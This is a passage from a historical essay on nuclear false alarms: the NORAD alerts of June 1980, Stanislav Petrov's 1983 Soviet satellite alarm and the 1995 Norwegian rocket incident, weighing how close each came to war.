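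Washington also could not be sure how the Soviet Union would interpret its precautionary alert. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw the alert might raise their own and start a chain reaction. A defense official would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were equally good. On June 16, Ambassador Dobrynin asked the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, about the alerts, and Muskie answered that human judgment was the safeguard against a false signal leading to war.

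### Raising the alarm in order to end it

By the time the Pentagon's duty officer convened the first conference on June 3, the data looked absurd. Shortly afterward the display showed 220 ICBMs, all supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that everyone at the four command posts was convinced the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the data differed from post to post.

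The duty officer nevertheless raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, the fourth in eight months. The senators explained this as "a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everybody knew there was no threat. Brown told Carter only that the officer had raised the level and asked NORAD for an assessment. According to Budura, NORAD had judged the information false about nine minutes earlier.

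It is hard to see why the Pentagon needed to convene a higher-level conference to end the incident. NORAD's commander could have ended the Missile Display Conference by judging that there was no threat. The duty officer may have wanted that judgment made in a more formal setting, with senior people listening. But the Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because the Pentagon had convened the higher-level conference. The Atlantic Command added to the confusion near the end by wrongly reporting indications of submarine-launched missiles.

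### Why the crews went out again on June 6

After June 3, engineers changed the computer program to recognize the error and interrupt any false message. The command posts also began keeping a secure telephone line open at all times, an arrangement called Voice Tell, so officers could quickly override false computer data. NORAD then returned its computers to their June 3 configuration, hoping the error would recur and reveal its source.

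The error did recur, and the new program did not catch it at once. That afternoon, Odom told Brzezinski in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the false information was almost identical to that of June 3. This time officers did not escalate the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, and the president's command post did not move, but some SAC crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

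SAC had not yet changed its rule, so its officers still had to take the required step on any indication of attack. An open telephone line lets officers correct a false report quickly, but it doesn't delay that step. NORAD's effort to reproduce the fault should have made another false display less surprising. NORAD had warned all users before its test in March, but the surviving accounts of June 6 do not show whether SAC's duty officer expected a false display that day.

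SAC could not simply have ignored its screens until the repairs were finished, since a real attack might have come in the meantime. Brown also wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. That concern justifies taking the second display seriously, but not keeping the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended, unless SAC had some undisclosed reason for doubt. SAC seems to have waited for the numbers on its screen to stop before ending the alert.

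### Brzezinski's 3 a.m. phone call

The June 3 alarm may be the source of the most famous story about these incidents, which Gates told in a 1996 memoir as Brzezinski had recounted it to him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski wanted confirmation of the launch and the targets before calling the president, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

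Gates ended the story by saying that someone had mistakenly put exercise tapes into the computer. That detail points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive dated the call to November 9 when it published documents on the alarms in 2012. Kimball places the call on June 3, 1980, and several details fit that night better. The first false display appeared shortly before 2:30 a.m. The numbers on the screens rose from 200 to 2,020, close to Gates's 250 and 2,200. The usual figure for November is 1,400. In 2020 the Archive published a remark by Odom about the June 3 conference call: "I monitored the call last night – eerie".

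Odom's remark strengthens the case for June but makes the story harder to believe. If the Pentagon brought him into the Threat Assessment Conference on June 3, as it had in October 1979, he joined at 2:49, when all the command posts already believed that the data were false. He would have had to fit three calls to Brzezinski around the time of that eight-minute conference and report an all-out attack in the second, although NORAD had rejected the data before the conference began. In the remark, Odom also seems to be telling the news to someone who had slept through the night rather than reminding someone who had expected to die.

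The surviving White House papers do not mention the call either. A few days after June 3, Brzezinski (1980) answered Carter's technical questions about the alarm in *Missile Warning Incident* without mentioning a call in the night. Odom's memo of June 6 compared the two alarms and also did not mention a call. These papers are short, and Brzezinski may have preferred not to put a call like that in writing, so this doesn't settle the matter.

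Brzezinski or Gates most likely combined several alarms into one story. The Pentagon did call Odom before dawn in October 1979, and there was an exercise scenario that November. The large numbers and the hour match the June 1980 alarm. Brzezinski may well have received a call on one of those nights, but the version in which Carter was one minute from hearing of an all-out attack rests on Gates's memory of Brzezinski's story, so it is weak evidence of how close any of these alarms came to war.

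### Judgment and the checklist

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war on June 3 or June 6, and that the system as a whole had worked. The machines had produced false information, they wrote, but "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented any irrevocable reaction.

The same records also support a harsher judgment, that people were in control throughout but mostly used that control to carry out procedures. Officers recognized the false alarm within two or three minutes but took 33 minutes to end it, longer than an ICBM needs to arrive from Russia. In the meantime they started engines, raised the level of the conference and launched a command aircraft, although the sensors had shown nothing from the start. Three days later SAC sent its crews out again. The procedures covered how to respond to a display of incoming missiles, but apparently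 offered no quick way to declare the display untrustworthy and stop.

Both judgments are right, but about different decisions. Nobody proposed launching weapons, and a launch would have required senior people to make choices that they never came close to making. The precautions followed from the checklist, and the officers' doubts did little to limit them. Human judgment protected the country where the procedures left room for it, so the officers' good sense on June 3 would have helped much less if the checklist had called for something more serious than starting engines.

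The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray or planted data. A checklist helps in a crisis because people under great pressure have no time to invent a procedure. But the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every possible situation, and they asked, without answering, whether controllers had enough training to balance a checklist against their own judgment. The possibility of planted data makes that question harder, because an officer who has learned to suspect a trick may hesitate to dismiss even an obviously faulty screen.

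### The repairs

NORAD first switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which avoided the faulty device altogether. In exchange its officers lost some of the displays that helped them analyze an attack in detail. The longer-lasting changes dealt with the message, the people who sent it and the people who received it:

- NORAD gave the line-check message a new format, which reported the state of the communications system and contained no missile counts.
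- Its command post gained a display of what it was sending to the others, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real attack message went out.
- New programs traced each message through the equipment to make sure that the output matched the input. Engineers also added an error check, which attaches a short code calculated from the message so that the receiver can detect altered digits.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Budura's version of the rule was that SAC would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data arrived.

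The new message format would have prevented all three alarms, even with the same bad chip in place, because a corrupted line check could still have been unreadable but could not have been mistaken for a report of 2,020 missiles. The instruction to SAC covers a wider range of failures. It keeps crews from being sent to their bombers on false data from NORAD alone, whatever caused the error, although such data can still arrive. GAO concluded in 1981 that the changes to messages and procedures should prevent false alerts like those of June 1980.

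Officers also needed a common understanding of the new rules. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo dated June 14, reports that the Joint Chiefs' director of operations sent the commands a clarification on June 12 and went over it with them in a conference call the next day. The government declassified the memo in January 2025 but withheld the passage explaining what the commands were to do.

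Brown told Carter in July that, despite the repairs, an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. In the week after the second alarm, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission rather than leave the review to the Joint Chiefs and SAC. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could respond when he chose and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

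## September 1983: a Soviet satellite mistakes sunlight for missiles

Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites signaled that missiles were rising from the United States, probably because they had picked up sunlight. This false alarm began with a sensor, unlike the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when the satellites and radars worked correctly and officers found the mistake by comparing their screens with the sensors.

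The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Years later he became famous as the man who saved the world. Whether he deserves that title depends largely on how Soviet commanders planned to respond to a warning.

### Satellites that watched the edge of the Earth

Soviet radars gave leaders at most 15 minutes of warning. The Soviet Union hoped to extend this to about 30 minutes with satellites called Oko, Russian for "eye" (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

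American warning satellites watch the Earth from fixed positions above the equator. The Soviet Oko satellites followed long, narrow orbits that carried them high over northern Europe, where they saw the American missile fields at the very edge of the Earth's disk. Each satellite could watch the fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who has written much of what outsiders know about the system.

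From this grazing angle, a missile that had climbed a few miles stood out against black space. Forden and colleagues believe that the detectors also had a filter that passed only a narrow band of infrared light. In that band, hot exhaust glows strongly and cold air absorbs most of the sunlight. Light from the ground or low clouds near the edge of the disk had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, so little of it should have arrived. The same air hid a missile until it was at least 10 to 15 kilometers up. The designers gave up seeing the first minute or so of a missile's flight in exchange for fewer false alarms.

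The usual explanation for this sideways view is that Soviet engineers lacked detectors that could pick out a missile against the bright Earth. Podvig thinks this was only part of the reason. Planners wanted the satellites to detect only ICBMs launched from American territory, so they didn't need a view of the whole globe. A satellite in a fixed position over the United States would also have been out of sight of any ground station in the Soviet Union.

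The early satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military nevertheless put the system on combat duty in 1982.

### How sunlight could look like a launch

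Forden and colleagues used the satellite's orbit and the position of the sun to work out what probably happened. That night, a few days after the autumn equinox, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was watching the United States and had nearly reached the highest point of its orbit. It was dark in northern Europe, below the satellite, but still day in Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base had a large ICBM field. In their reconstruction, the satellite, the missile field and the sun lined up just as the alarm went off.

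They suppose that scattered clouds lay high above Malmstrom, over most of the air that was supposed to absorb unwanted sunlight. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but at this unusual angle they could act as mirrors and send a much stronger beam toward the satellite. The computer would have counted another launch each time another cloud reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The grazing view had been chosen to keep sunlight out of the detector, but it made this kind of reflection possible.

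The three authors call this a guess. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. That supports sunlight as the cause, but it doesn't establish that there were clouds over Malmstrom or that they acted as mirrors. The date matters too, because a semi-official Russian history by N. G. Zavaliy places the episode in July, which would rule out the equinox but is probably an error.

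According to Chatham House, a research institute in London, Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched the first, a detail that fits the reconstruction poorly. If he did, either the sun dazzled several satellites in different positions at once or the ground computer made the same error with all their data. In the second case, a common-cause failure, the satellites' agreement would have been no evidence of an attack.

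### Petrov's shift

The satellites sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a military center about 70 kilometers southwest of Moscow. Petrov was on duty there because a colleague was sick. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and Chatham House thinks this made him more ready than other officers to question it.

*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells the first minutes from a book by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov. A siren went off and the word "LAUNCH" lit up in red on a wall panel. The system rated the report as highly reliable. It then reported more launches, five in all, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". About 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked toward Petrov's post on a mezzanine, according to the Sun Journal, an American newspaper. He told them over an intercom to sit down and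 get on with their work. He recalled that his legs felt like cotton.

The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They could also look at pictures from the satellite's telescopes, which showed no missile. Chatham House attributes this to poor weather, in which case it was weak evidence that the alarm was false. Petrov had several other reasons for doubting the computer:

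- He had learned in training that an American attack would be massive, and nobody would start a war with five missiles.
- All five appeared to come from a single base.
- A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him, even in a tense year.
- The system was new, and he knew that it had faults.
- It had given the report its highest reliability rating, which he thought was technically impossible under the conditions that night.

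Petrov also noted that no radar had confirmed the launches. This was a poor reason for doubt so early, because even in a real attack Soviet radars would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour. He decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

That left the small number of missiles as his best argument, but it relied on an inference about American strategy, and he could not be sure that the count would stop at five. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. A larger error would have looked more like the attack that Petrov had been trained to expect. Geoffrey Forden, who did much of the work on the sunlight explanation, suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that if the clouds had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake.

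### Did he report the alarm or sit on it?

In the most dramatic versions, Petrov kept the alarm to himself. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, based on an interview 30 years later, he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, in breach of his instructions. Kimball also writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that he "took no action".

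In other accounts, Petrov telephoned the command. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called after two minutes to say that the alarm was false and the computer had failed. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a skeptical article from a Moscow research institute, quotes this statement and criticizes him for changing his story between interviews. In some he said he had relied on the operators who watched the telescope pictures, and in others that he had not been allowed to use their information.

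Much of the conflict disappears if the computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that it probably did, and that the warning reached the General Staff's command center, at the top of the military hierarchy. Forden and colleagues note that people there seem to have been calling Petrov for more information. If the alarm was automatic, Petrov could not have kept it secret. He could refuse to confirm it, and a retelling could easily turn that into a refusal to pass it on.

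So the General Staff most likely received an automatic warning of a missile attack and, within a few minutes, Petrov's judgment that it was false. This is a reconstruction, because no Soviet document about that night is publicly known. It rests mainly on the memory of one man, who first spoke publicly about the events in the 1990s.

### Who else would have had to believe it

The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, a page from the former Minuteman site that Petrov visited in 2007, credits his decision with preventing a mistaken retaliation. Podvig considers that an exaggeration, although he admires what Petrov did. Petrov could not order a launch, and Podvig lists three command centers above his that would have assessed the warning:

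1. The command post of the early-warning army, which oversaw the radars as well as the satellites.
2. The main command center of the Air Defense Forces, the service to which that army belonged.
3. The command center of the General Staff, which alone could begin the procedure for retaliation.

If the General Staff had accepted the warning, its duty officer would have set up a conference call with the political and military leaders, probably the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig thinks the most they could sensibly have done at that stage was issue what he calls a preliminary command.

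In peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. A preliminary command would first have had to connect the links for transmitting one. Leaders could issue this command, which did not itself order a launch, on evidence too weak to justify one. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which sunlight on clouds could not have provided.

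Podvig also thinks that somebody higher up would have recognized the alarm as false whatever Petrov said. Soviet officers had plenty of experience recognizing false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to show the system to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Commanders who planned to launch on warning would have had almost no time left by then, yet nobody had activated the procedure for retaliation.

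In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one of the centers recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it. Soviet officers evidently distrusted their equipment. This distrust protected them against false alarms but could have slowed their response to a real attack.

The September alarm was still more than routine, since the military set up a high-level commission that reported to the defense minister. PIR Center goes too far when it treats the night as an ordinary working moment. It quotes Vasily Lata, a retired general, as saying that the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the system for controlling the nuclear forces. His account is hard to reconcile with Podvig's evidence that the military had formally accepted Oko the year before and that alarms reached the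 General Staff with some regularity.

### Would Soviet leaders have waited for explosions?

Podvig's argument depends on Soviet leaders having planned to ride out an attack before retaliating. By his account, a government commission considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favor of this "deep second strike". In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to respond faster, by launching after the first nuclear explosions but while other warheads were still on their way. Podvig calls this "launch from under attack", which differs from the Joint Chiefs' "launch under attack".

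Blair took the opposite view, that launch on warning had become central to Soviet planning. The reference article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that leaders who heard of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide "would make a decision to retaliate". If that is right, the three command centers above Petrov were weaker protection than they seem, since officers there had very little time to judge an alarm from a computer that the designers trusted.

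Podvig once wrote something closer to Blair's position. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), he called both countries' warning satellites vital for a launch-on-warning capability, which he described as an important part of their deterrence. Translation accounts for some of the difference, because in the Russian text he used *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, which he now translates as launch under attack. But in his 2002 history he also traces the plan for a combined network of satellites and radars to about 1972 and says the network was meant to make launch on warning possible. Soviet planners evidently wanted the option, whether or not they meant to rely on it.

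Podvig agrees that the Soviet Union could technically have launched on warning, but argues that this would have been extremely risky because the country had no radars close to American territory. The satellites could confirm an attack but could not give leaders more time to decide. The claim that Oko would double the warning from 15 minutes to 30 can still be true, because the extra minutes are useful only to leaders who will act on satellite data alone.

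Official plans also don't reliably show what leaders would do. Soviet commanders may have had as little faith in riding out an attack as General Butler's American colleagues, and Podvig acknowledges that the record is fragmentary and based mostly on memoirs and interviews. Russia's published doctrine has included launch on warning since 2020, but that is poor evidence about 1983.

For this alarm, though, Podvig has the better argument, and it doesn't depend entirely on his view of Soviet posture. Even leaders willing to launch on warning would have had to act on a report of five missiles from a single new satellite system. If they had waited about 15 minutes, their radars would have shown that nothing was coming. Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button". The evidence doesn't support that much certainty, but a launch that night does look very unlikely.

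### The autumn of 1983

The strongest reason to doubt this reassuring conclusion is that the false alarm came when relations between the superpowers were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had started Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. Agents sent in exaggerated reports, which made officials in Moscow want more. By 1983 Andropov was the Soviet leader, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe.

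On September 1, less than four weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. According to Chatham House, controllers had confused the airliner on radar with an American spy plane that had been in the area. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which should have suggested a civilian aircraft, but nobody on the ground reacted.

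The Air Defense Forces ran the first two of the three command centers above Petrov's. They had just misread radar data, overlooked a contrary report and shot down the airliner, killing hundreds of people. An air defense command could ordinarily fire on an aircraft on its own authority, but a nuclear launch needed approval from the country's leaders. The disaster therefore suggests that the Air Defense Forces might have endorsed a false warning, but it is weaker evidence that the leaders would have launched missiles in response.

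Chatham House argues that fear of an American attack made the warning more believable. But Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, and in September 1983 there was neither, so Petrov could still find a sudden attack implausible. He might have decided differently during a real confrontation, with American forces on alert. That November, NATO officers practiced releasing nuclear weapons in the Able Archer exercise, which alarmed at least some people in Moscow. The satellites still had no backup and could have produced a second false alarm that month.

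### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

Leaders who plan to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating risk being killed by the first ones. The Soviet Union addressed this risk with a communication system called Perimeter, which took shape in the 1980s and may not have been ready in September 1983. Its rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

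According to Podvig, a preliminary command would authorize a reserve command post to issue a launch order only if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that it had lost both the political leadership and the central command post of the General Staff. The National Security Archive describes a few officers deep in an underground bunker who could then launch the rockets. It calls the system "semi-automatic" and reports that Blair was uneasy about so much automation and so few people.

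Soviet documents cited by Podvig indicate that Perimeter never operated automatically, contrary to the popular account of a "Dead Hand" in which a computer would order the launch with no human involved. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a period of threat after warning the adversary, but the idea did not win enough support. How much freedom the officers in the bunker had is still unknown, and the National Security Archive thinks that only Russian declassification can clear up Perimeter's history.

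Perimeter should have made a false alarm from the satellites less dangerous. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if Moscow is destroyed has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and can issue the preliminary command and wait. But that command would have moved part of the decision to people in a bunker at a time when communications might be failing. Issuing it because of sunlight would have removed one of the safeguards against the next mistake, though it would not have started a war by itself. Petrov made even that step less likely by calling the alarm false within minutes.

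### A second viewing angle

The Soviet Union later changed the hardware and software of its warning system to filter out reflections like those of September 1983. In 1984 it began keeping an Oko satellite in a fixed position above the equator, over the Atlantic. This satellite saw the American missile fields from a different direction, so sunlight reflected off clouds toward one satellite would probably not reach another at the same moment.

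The Soviet Union planned the new satellites before the false alarm, though Forden took them to be an expensive response to it. Podvig found that the Soviet Union had registered a position for them in 1981 and originally expected to start using it in 1982. Cosmos 1546, the first of them to go into regular service, reached that position in May 1984, so the alarm may have hurried the plan along.

The second angle worked well against reflections that depend on the satellite's position. But both satellites used the same kind of infrared detector, and the new one could also be blinded by the sun or by light from clouds, so the pair did not provide dual phenomenology. Soviet officers still had to wait for the radars for an independent check.

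Petrov's superiors first praised him and promised him a reward, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, but he never received it. They later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post, and he retired early. Petrov thought that investigators wanted to blame a person rather than admit that the military had rushed the system into service. He said in 2004 that for him to be decorated, someone else would have had to "take the rap", above all the scientists who had built the system. The lesson for other duty officers was that correctly rejecting a computer's warning could damage their careers more than passing it on.

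## January 1995: a Norwegian research rocket alarms Russia

On the morning of January 25, 1995, a Russian early-warning radar picked up a research rocket climbing from northern Norway, and the radar's crew reported a possible missile. The radar was working properly and had detected a real object, as at Mount Hebo in October 1979. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase. If he had, this is the only false alarm known to have reached a national leader before it was over.

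### Why it looked like a Trident

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, 21 meters long and weighing about six tons. Its instruments were meant to study a fountain of plasma, or electrically charged gas, that rises thousands of miles from the upper atmosphere near the pole. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, the payload flew north over the Svalbard archipelago and reached a height of nearly 1,500 kilometers. Higgins (1995) reported in *How Boris saved the Kremlin* that the flight from the Andøya range lasted 23 minutes. Norway had launched more than 600 research rockets from there, but this was the largest. Norwegian officials said the rocket never came within about 300 kilometers of the Russian border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995).

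The radar stood near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula in Russia's far northwest. Forden and colleagues worked out what its crew would have seen. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third also burned out below the radar's horizon, but momentum carried it into view. It then trailed the rest of the rocket, much like the discarded first stage of a Trident, the main American submarine-launched missile. The fourth stage climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident flying on its second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the same point as a Trident would. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm at these signs.

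A single missile flying away from Russia could still look like the start of an attack, because nuclear explosions at high altitude can blind radars. The rocket's path crossed the route that Minuteman missiles would take from their main fields to Moscow, so it could have been a Trident whose warheads would explode there and hide the missiles coming behind it. If more Tridents followed from the Atlantic, they could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them.

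In the first minutes the crew could not rule out a direct attack either. *NATO Expansion* (Roberts, 1998), a US Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record, reproduces the fullest account of the alert, by the journalist David Hoffman. In it, General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, said that the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometers on a different trajectory. That is plausible, since a rocket that can climb 1,500 kilometers can travel at least twice as far at a lower angle. Either distance would have been enough to reach Moscow, which is less than 2,000 kilometers from Andøya.

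Russia could use its Oko satellites to test the idea of a blinding attack. Blinding the radars to hide ICBMs would make little sense if none had been launched, and the satellites, which had a full constellation by 1995, showed no launches from the American missile fields. Satellite data could therefore help disprove the radar report, just as radar data could have disproved the satellite report in September 1983. But the satellites could not reliably detect launches from submarines, so Russia couldn't rule out an attack by other Tridents. Forden and colleagues suggest that this gap may be why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, almost to the top of its flight, before ending the alert.

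General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff, later boasted that three separate stations had tracked the rocket. All three were tracking the same real object, so their agreement could confirm that the rocket existed but not whether it was a weapon.

### Where the notice went

Norway had announced the launch through several channels. On December 21, 1994, its foreign ministry sent a note to the embassies in Oslo, although a Norwegian military spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the date was December 14. The note listed three rockets, to be launched between January 15 and February 10, and the areas of sea where their parts would fall. Higgins adds that Norway put a notice on the international network for airlines and air traffic control. On launch day, it broadcast the time and place on the radio frequencies used by ships and informed regional air traffic controllers. A Russian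 scientist was visiting the range that day.

Roberts told the Senate that the letter "got lost in the mail". That is unlikely, because a Russian government spokesman, Valery Grishin, said on the day of the launch that Norway had fully informed Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*. Chatham House cites a more believable claim, that the Russian Foreign Ministry failed to pass the notice to the General Staff. Podvig also thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and may not have reached the early-warning command center either. No published Russian record shows which office had it last.

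Even if the note had reached the radar crew, it might not have prevented the alarm. The Norwegian ministry had written it largely for shipping. Because the scientists needed the right conditions in the sky, the note listed 27 possible launch days, with a seven-hour window on each. It identified the Black Brant XII as a four-stage rocket but didn't include its size, the height it would reach, or the fact that it was bigger than anything launched from Andøya before. An officer used to Norwegian research rockets might have expected another small one. Podvig thinks the rocket's size may have contributed to the alarm. Ships and air traffic controllers received the exact launch time, but they had no obvious reason to forward it to a missile-warning radar.

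### What happened that day

The rocket came down at 9:48 a.m. Moscow time. At 4:15 that afternoon, a military source phoned the Russian news agency Interfax and said that Russian forces had intercepted a combat missile. Russia had no missile defenses in the region capable of this, and Interfax withdrew the story within about an hour. By then the dollar had risen against the German mark, and a Norwegian bank had phoned the Andøya range to ask if it was responsible. A false news report therefore started the worldwide scare more than six hours after the rocket landed. Russia's new ambassador in Oslo called the affair a misunderstanding.

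Yeltsin revived the story on January 26, when he told Interfax that he had used his "black" suitcase with the button for the first time, had immediately contacted the defense minister and his generals, and had followed the rocket's whole flight. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* noted at the time that it was unclear whether he meant the nuclear command system or some other communications case.

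Much of the detail about how the alarm could have reached him comes from Hoffman's interview with Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the nuclear briefcase. According to Devyanin, the radar officers knew they might be reprimanded for sending a panicky false signal, but they also remembered Mathias Rust, the German teenager who flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses in 1987 and landed in Red Square. A missile from Norway could also hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes, so they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty passed the alert upward because he, too, would rather risk a false alarm than be blamed for a disaster.

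An electronic network then activated three briefcases, known as Cheget. Yeltsin, Defense Minister Pavel Grachev and Kolesnikov each had one. The three men talked by telephone and followed the rocket on their terminals. They could use the briefcases to give permission for a launch, but the General Staff controlled the launch itself.

Devyanin helped create this equipment and understood how an alert was supposed to travel, so he is a good source on the procedure. But he may have been describing how the system should have worked rather than what he knew had happened that morning.

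### How far up the alarm went

Nikolai Sokov, who had worked in the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry, gives a similar account. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Russian and Western versions of the incident, quotes him as saying that computers classed the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system all the way up to Yeltsin's briefcase. Officials assessed the situation and the alert ended within minutes. Sokov added that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews at the missile bases.

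Blair told Hoffman that the strategic forces did receive a signal to increase their readiness. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, was vaguer in his 1996 testimony to Congress. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) quotes him as describing something less than a full alert, "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness".

PBS Frontline's *a close call*, a page accompanying an American television documentary, gives the most dramatic version, in which submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for combat and Russian commanders waited four minutes for an order to launch. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* repeats the part about the submarines. PBS Frontline names no source for these orders. It also says the rocket fell into the sea eight minutes after the alarm, which cannot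 be right. The radar must have detected the rocket within the first two minutes or so, because the fourth stage was still burning when it came into view and burned out 93 seconds after launch. Eight minutes later, the rocket was still near the top of its flight and more than ten minutes from coming down. The eight-minute figure may be a garbled version of the time Russian officers took to dismiss the alarm.

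Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone to the top of the chain of command, but by 2020 he thought it highly unlikely that it had reached Yeltsin. He told Russia Matters that the alarm had probably reached the command center of the early-warning army, the first of the three centers above Petrov's in 1983. He found it "quite plausible" that officials had staged a scene with the briefcase for Yeltsin the next day.

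Podvig writes in his 2025 paper that no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that the briefcases were active on January 25. He cites a 2014 message from Blair as evidence for the demonstration the next day. The source is striking because Blair's remarks in 1998 had supported the more alarming account, but a private message sent nearly two decades after the event is still thin support.

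Yeltsin was already talking about the briefcase at the start of his trip on the 26th, so anyone who staged a scene for him that day had to do it early in the morning or on the way. This was possible because the briefcase traveled with him. A staged scene would also explain how he could describe tracking the rocket from beginning to end if nobody had told him about it during its flight.

Yeltsin was an unreliable witness. He said the rocket was "not so big" and that Norway had not expected Russia to spot it, but it was the largest Andøya had ever launched and carried transmitters that made it easy to find. He also said the military knew within a minute where it would come down. If that was true, he never faced a decision about retaliation. If he was boasting again, his account of the briefcase is less credible too.

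Peter Pry, a former CIA official, nevertheless called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". He argued that no leader of a nuclear power had before opened such a briefcase in the face of a seemingly real threat, when an immediate launch was possible. This ranking depends almost entirely on whether Yeltsin opened the briefcase, which is the least certain part of the story. Even if he did, Podvig argues, the most that he and his generals could have done under the standard procedure was to issue the preliminary command, which is not a launch order. No account claims that they issued it. Podvig rated the incident's seriousness at about three out of ten.

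There is good evidence that the radar raised an alarm and that word of it reached some command center in Moscow. The evidence for Yeltsin's claim about the briefcase is weaker, and Podvig's doubts seem justified, though they don't disprove it. The reports that the forces went on alert have the least support, since they conflict with Sokov's account and cite no documents or named witnesses.

### Reasons to exaggerate

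Russia had sent troops into the breakaway republic of Chechnya in December 1994, and the campaign was going badly. Yeltsin's trip to Lipetsk was his first outside Moscow since then. *Yeltsin goes to the provinces for reassurance* (Higgins, 1995) reported that he complained there that the media kept calling the army weak. Yeltsin suggested that somebody had launched the rocket to test Russia. Kolesnikov linked the rocket to the army's reputation more directly, saying he hoped that foreign observers who had studied Chechnya and written about the army's decline would note how well it had tracked the rocket. Within two days, the Russian newspaper Kommersant concluded that the rocket had been useful for propaganda and that Yeltsin might have mentioned the briefcase to bring the West to its senses.

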